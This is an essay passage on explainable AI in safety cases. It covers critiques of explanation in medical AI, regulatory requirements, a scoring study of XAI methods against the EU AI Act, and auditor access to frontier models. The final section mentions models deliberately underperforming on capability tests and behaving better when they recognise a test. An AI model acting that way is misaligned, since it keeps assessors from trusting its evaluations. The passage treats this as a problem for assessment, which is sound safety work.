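Some critics think assessors should put their effort into claims 1 and 2. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) recommends rigorous validation inside and outside the hospitals where a model was developed, and advises against requiring explainability. The critics have good reason to doubt explanation methods. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports on a study of medical images that found saliency maps too unreliable to validate individual clinical decisions.

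Medicine also has a long record of treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Some treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that they were wrong. Researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent the disease, but stopped the trial early because these people developed cancer more often than the comparison group.

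Insisting on explanations can cause deaths if it leads hospitals to choose a less accurate model. If an opaque model is correct for 90 per cent of patients and a readable one for 88 per cent, the readable model makes 200 more mistakes for every 10,000 patients.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that validation and explanation can be used together. They agree that thorough validation should be the default, and that explanations are generally not evidence that a treatment works. But clinical trials are slow and expensive, their participants often differ from ordinary patients, and their results can quickly become outdated. Cinà and colleagues want developers to use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins. A trial could also have revealed the danger of the pneumonia model, but only after some patients with asthma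 had received less care.

Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison with drugs. Hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines because operators have to know how the machines can fail, and people who use an AI system may need the same kind of knowledge. How much explanation they need depends on the tool and the data. A tool that runs in the background to speed up image reconstruction may need none, while one that predicts complications may need to give reasons that a doctor can assess. A doctor can judge whether a patient's glucose level is a sensible reason for a prediction, but when a saliency map highlights a kidney, she cannot tell whether the model has recognised the kidney or something else in the same place.

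Their strongest point is that explanations can help predict failures in conditions that the tests do not cover. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) cites a 2018 study of a model that was supposed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on marks specific to each hospital. More X-rays from the same hospitals would contain the same marks, so testing on them could miss the fault. Tests at other hospitals might reveal a drop in accuracy, but the developer would still need to know the cause to predict where else the model would fail.

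Rare conditions may be missing from the tests. If a condition affects a proportion p of patients, the probability that a random test sample of n patients contains nobody with it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 231 patients, this is 10 per cent for a condition that affects one patient in 100, and 63 per cent for one that affects one in 500. Even if the sample includes a few such patients, that is too few to measure the model's accuracy for them.

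However, a post hoc explanation may not cover these patients either. Attributions for the 231 test patients describe the model's behaviour on those patients, and Günther and colleagues showed that they may reveal little about others if the model is complex. An interpretable model is better evidence because an assessor can work out what it would do with an untested combination of inputs. With an opaque model, an explanation is most useful for suggesting new tests. For instance, an attribution that highlights a hospital's mark on an X-ray gives the developer a reason to remove the mark and see whether the diagnosis changes.

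Another argument for explanations is that patients benefit from a model only if doctors use it well, so a slightly less accurate model could lead to better treatment if doctors understood it better. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors working with AI more accurate. This is possible, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit on average across the experiments they combined. A safety case should therefore count explanations as helping doctors only if an experiment with the actual system supports claim 5.

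*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable. The safety case makes this disagreement easier to manage, because an assessor can ask whether a test could directly establish each claim. Tests are the best evidence of how often the ventilator model errs on patients like those in the sample. An explanation of what the model relies on is more useful for judging whether it would still work with unfamiliar equipment.

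### What official bodies ask for

Official texts set different requirements for different readers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four voluntary principles in 2021, and the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 matches methods to the aims of different groups. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on providers, which develop high-risk systems and put them on the market. The EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) has guidance on machine learning in aircraft, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on software that supports clinical decisions.

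| Text | Reader | What the reader should receive |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's four principles | the people an explanation is meant for | reasons that they understand and that correctly reflect how the system works |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | developers, users, policymakers and others | whatever suits their aim |
| AI Act, Article 11 | authorities that check compliance | technical documentation of the system's design, logic and performance |
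| AI Act, Article 13 | deployers, the organisations that use the system | enough information to interpret its output and use it appropriately |
| AI Act, Article 14 | people who oversee the system in use | an understanding of its abilities and limits, and the means to override it |
| EASA guidance | engineers, certifiers and investigators | detailed information about how the model works and what it did |
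| EASA guidance | crew | a relevant explanation in time to act on it |
| FDA guidance, 2026 | health professionals | the basis for a recommendation, so that they can review it independently |

NIST treats understanding and accuracy as separate principles, so an explanation can satisfy its reader and still be inaccurate. Neither NIST nor the ISO specification sets a minimum for how accurate an explanation must be. NIST's fourth principle is that a system should operate only under the conditions for which it was designed and when it is sufficiently confident in its output. An assessor needs information about those conditions and the system's confidence for claim 2 of the safety case.

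The AI Act is binding but does not specify an explanation method. Shortly before the Act was published, Pavlidis (2024) wrote in *Unlocking the Black Box* that the exact techniques and requirements still had to be determined and tested in practice. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output. A provider might meet this requirement with clear instructions for a simple model and feature attributions for a complex one. Articles 11, 13 and 14 also serve different readers from Article 86, which is for people affected by a decision.

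The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an independent assessment under other EU law.

EASA distinguishes between engineers and crew because an engineer has months to study a model, while a pilot may have seconds to decide whether to follow its advice. A long explanation could distract the pilot from the aircraft, just as, in the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, details of a pricing model seemed to distract people from the apartments.

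The FDA's guidance covers which software counts as a medical device. US law exempts some decision-support software if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on it. A program that recommends a drug and shows the clinical guideline it used could meet this condition without any method from explainable AI. An opaque program is allowed but must follow the rules for medical devices. The law therefore treats a health professional's ability to check the software as a partial substitute for official assessment, although the experiments on overreliance suggest that many people who could check advice do not.

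The main readers of a bank's model explanations are its own model reviewers, followed by its supervisor. Many rules on model risk were written when banks used simpler models. The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, argued in 2025 that banks may struggle to meet such rules with complex AI, partly because explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable. It suggested that supervisors could accept a less explainable model that performs better, provided the bank manages the additional risk. Canada's guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027, covers AI models and scales its expectations to each model's risk. The 2026 US guidance on model risk leaves out generative AI, so it does not settle how far a bank must be able to explain a language model.

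These texts describe what the reader should be able to do, such as interpret an output or review a recommendation, but none specifies how much of a model's behaviour an explanation must cover. This fits the evidence that the right amount of explanation depends on the decision, but it also lets a company claim compliance without testing whether readers can do these things. A supervisor could address this by asking for the results of an experiment with the intended readers, as in claim 5.

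### Scoring methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to work out which methods could help companies comply with the Act. They assessed ten methods that work with any type of model and appeared in at least ten of 30 recent surveys. They scored each from 1 to 5 on seven properties, grouped under faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Robustness here means that an explanation is hard to manipulate and stays much the same when the input changes slightly.

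A legal expert among them then decided which properties each article requires. In their reading, Article 11 requires detailed explanations of the whole model that are available before any particular decision. They therefore exclude methods such as LIME and Anchors, which explain one prediction at a time. For each group of properties, they calculate

w = Σ λₛ·scoreₛ / Σ λₛ

The sum runs over the required properties s in that group. The weight λₛ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial requirement. Each score is divided by 5 so that the maximum is 1. A method's final score is the average of w over the groups. The table shows the three highest scores for Article 11, where every required property is mandatory.

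| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Level of detail | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Partial dependence plots | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

RuleSHAP summarises a model as a set of if-then rules chosen using SHAP values. A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average output changes as one input changes. SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14, scoring 0.84 to RuleSHAP's 0.70.

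Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores are meaningful only for comparing the methods they assessed and are not proof of compliance. ChatGPT drafted the scores for the properties. The researchers then reviewed them against the literature and changed every one, so the final numbers are their own judgements. The ranking did not change when they raised or lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2.

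That test leaves out the property scores, which are the more doubtful part. SHAP's faithfulness score for Article 11 comes from a 5 for including only relevant inputs, a 5 for leaving out only irrelevant ones and a 3 for completeness. Lowering one of the 5s to a 4 would tie SHAP with RuleSHAP for first place, and lowering both would reduce SHAP's final score to 0.71 and put RuleSHAP ahead. Lower scores would be easy to defend, because Sovrano and colleagues themselves note that the approximate calculations used in practice can be less faithful than exact SHAP values, and SHAP did poorly in the experiment by Bilodeau and colleagues.

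Changing the weights could not have revealed this weakness. Every weight for faithfulness under Article 11 is 1, so changing them all by the same amount cancels out in the formula. The framework is still a useful checklist, because it makes a company state which properties it thinks the law requires and rules out methods suited to the wrong kind of question. For an actual system, the company should replace the general scores with measurements of how faithful and stable the explanations are for its own model.

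### Frontier models and assessors' access

The methods that Sovrano and colleagues scored were designed mainly for models that classify or predict. Safety cases for the most capable language models must cover a much wider range of behaviour, and developers are still working out how to write them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, extends safety cases to the training stage.

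Whether such a safety case needs an explanation depends on its central claim. If a developer claims that its safeguards would stop a model from helping someone break into a bank's network, outside experts can try to get past them. If it claims that the model cannot help, they can test the model's skills, although it might deliberately underperform. The claim that a model could cause harm but would not is the hardest to support with tests, because the model may behave better when it recognises a test.

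Anthropic's study of when Claude Mythos Preview recognised a test shows how an explanation could help with that last claim. In a safety case, its results would be evidence of how well behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. The case would also have to include the claim that the researchers had interpreted the internal readings correctly. An outside assessor with only the published report would have to trust Anthropic on this.

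In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than the ability to send a model inputs and read its outputs. Access to the model's weights and activations would let them search for harmful inputs more efficiently, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, and intervene in its computation. Access to training data, code and internal documents would help them trace a fault to its source. The table applies this argument to methods described in earlier sections.

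| Access | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation, with the reasoning text | whether the model acknowledges hints that change its answers |
| Control over the text, including the start of the model's replies | whether it reveals behaviour that it conceals in conversation |
| Weights and activations | whether features have the effects that the developer reports |
| Training data and records | what caused a behaviour, and whether graders scored the chain of thought |

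Control over the text deserves more attention than it usually gets. The three best tools in the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues depended on it, and none required access to activations. An assessor limited to an ordinary chat window could not use them. Developers can grant this control without handing over the weights. They can also let assessors study the weights on the developers' computers, which lowers the risk of theft.

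Commitments made in September 2026 could give outsiders more of this access. Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a company can follow a model through training and question the people who made the decisions, which McDermid and colleagues consider essential to a justification. But a promise of access does not in itself oblige a developer to explain the model's behaviour. The value of that access depends on what the evaluators may inspect, whether they can run their own experiments, and whether they can publish results that the company dislikes. A developer that relies on their work in a safety case should say which claims the evaluators tested themselves and which they accepted from the company's documents.
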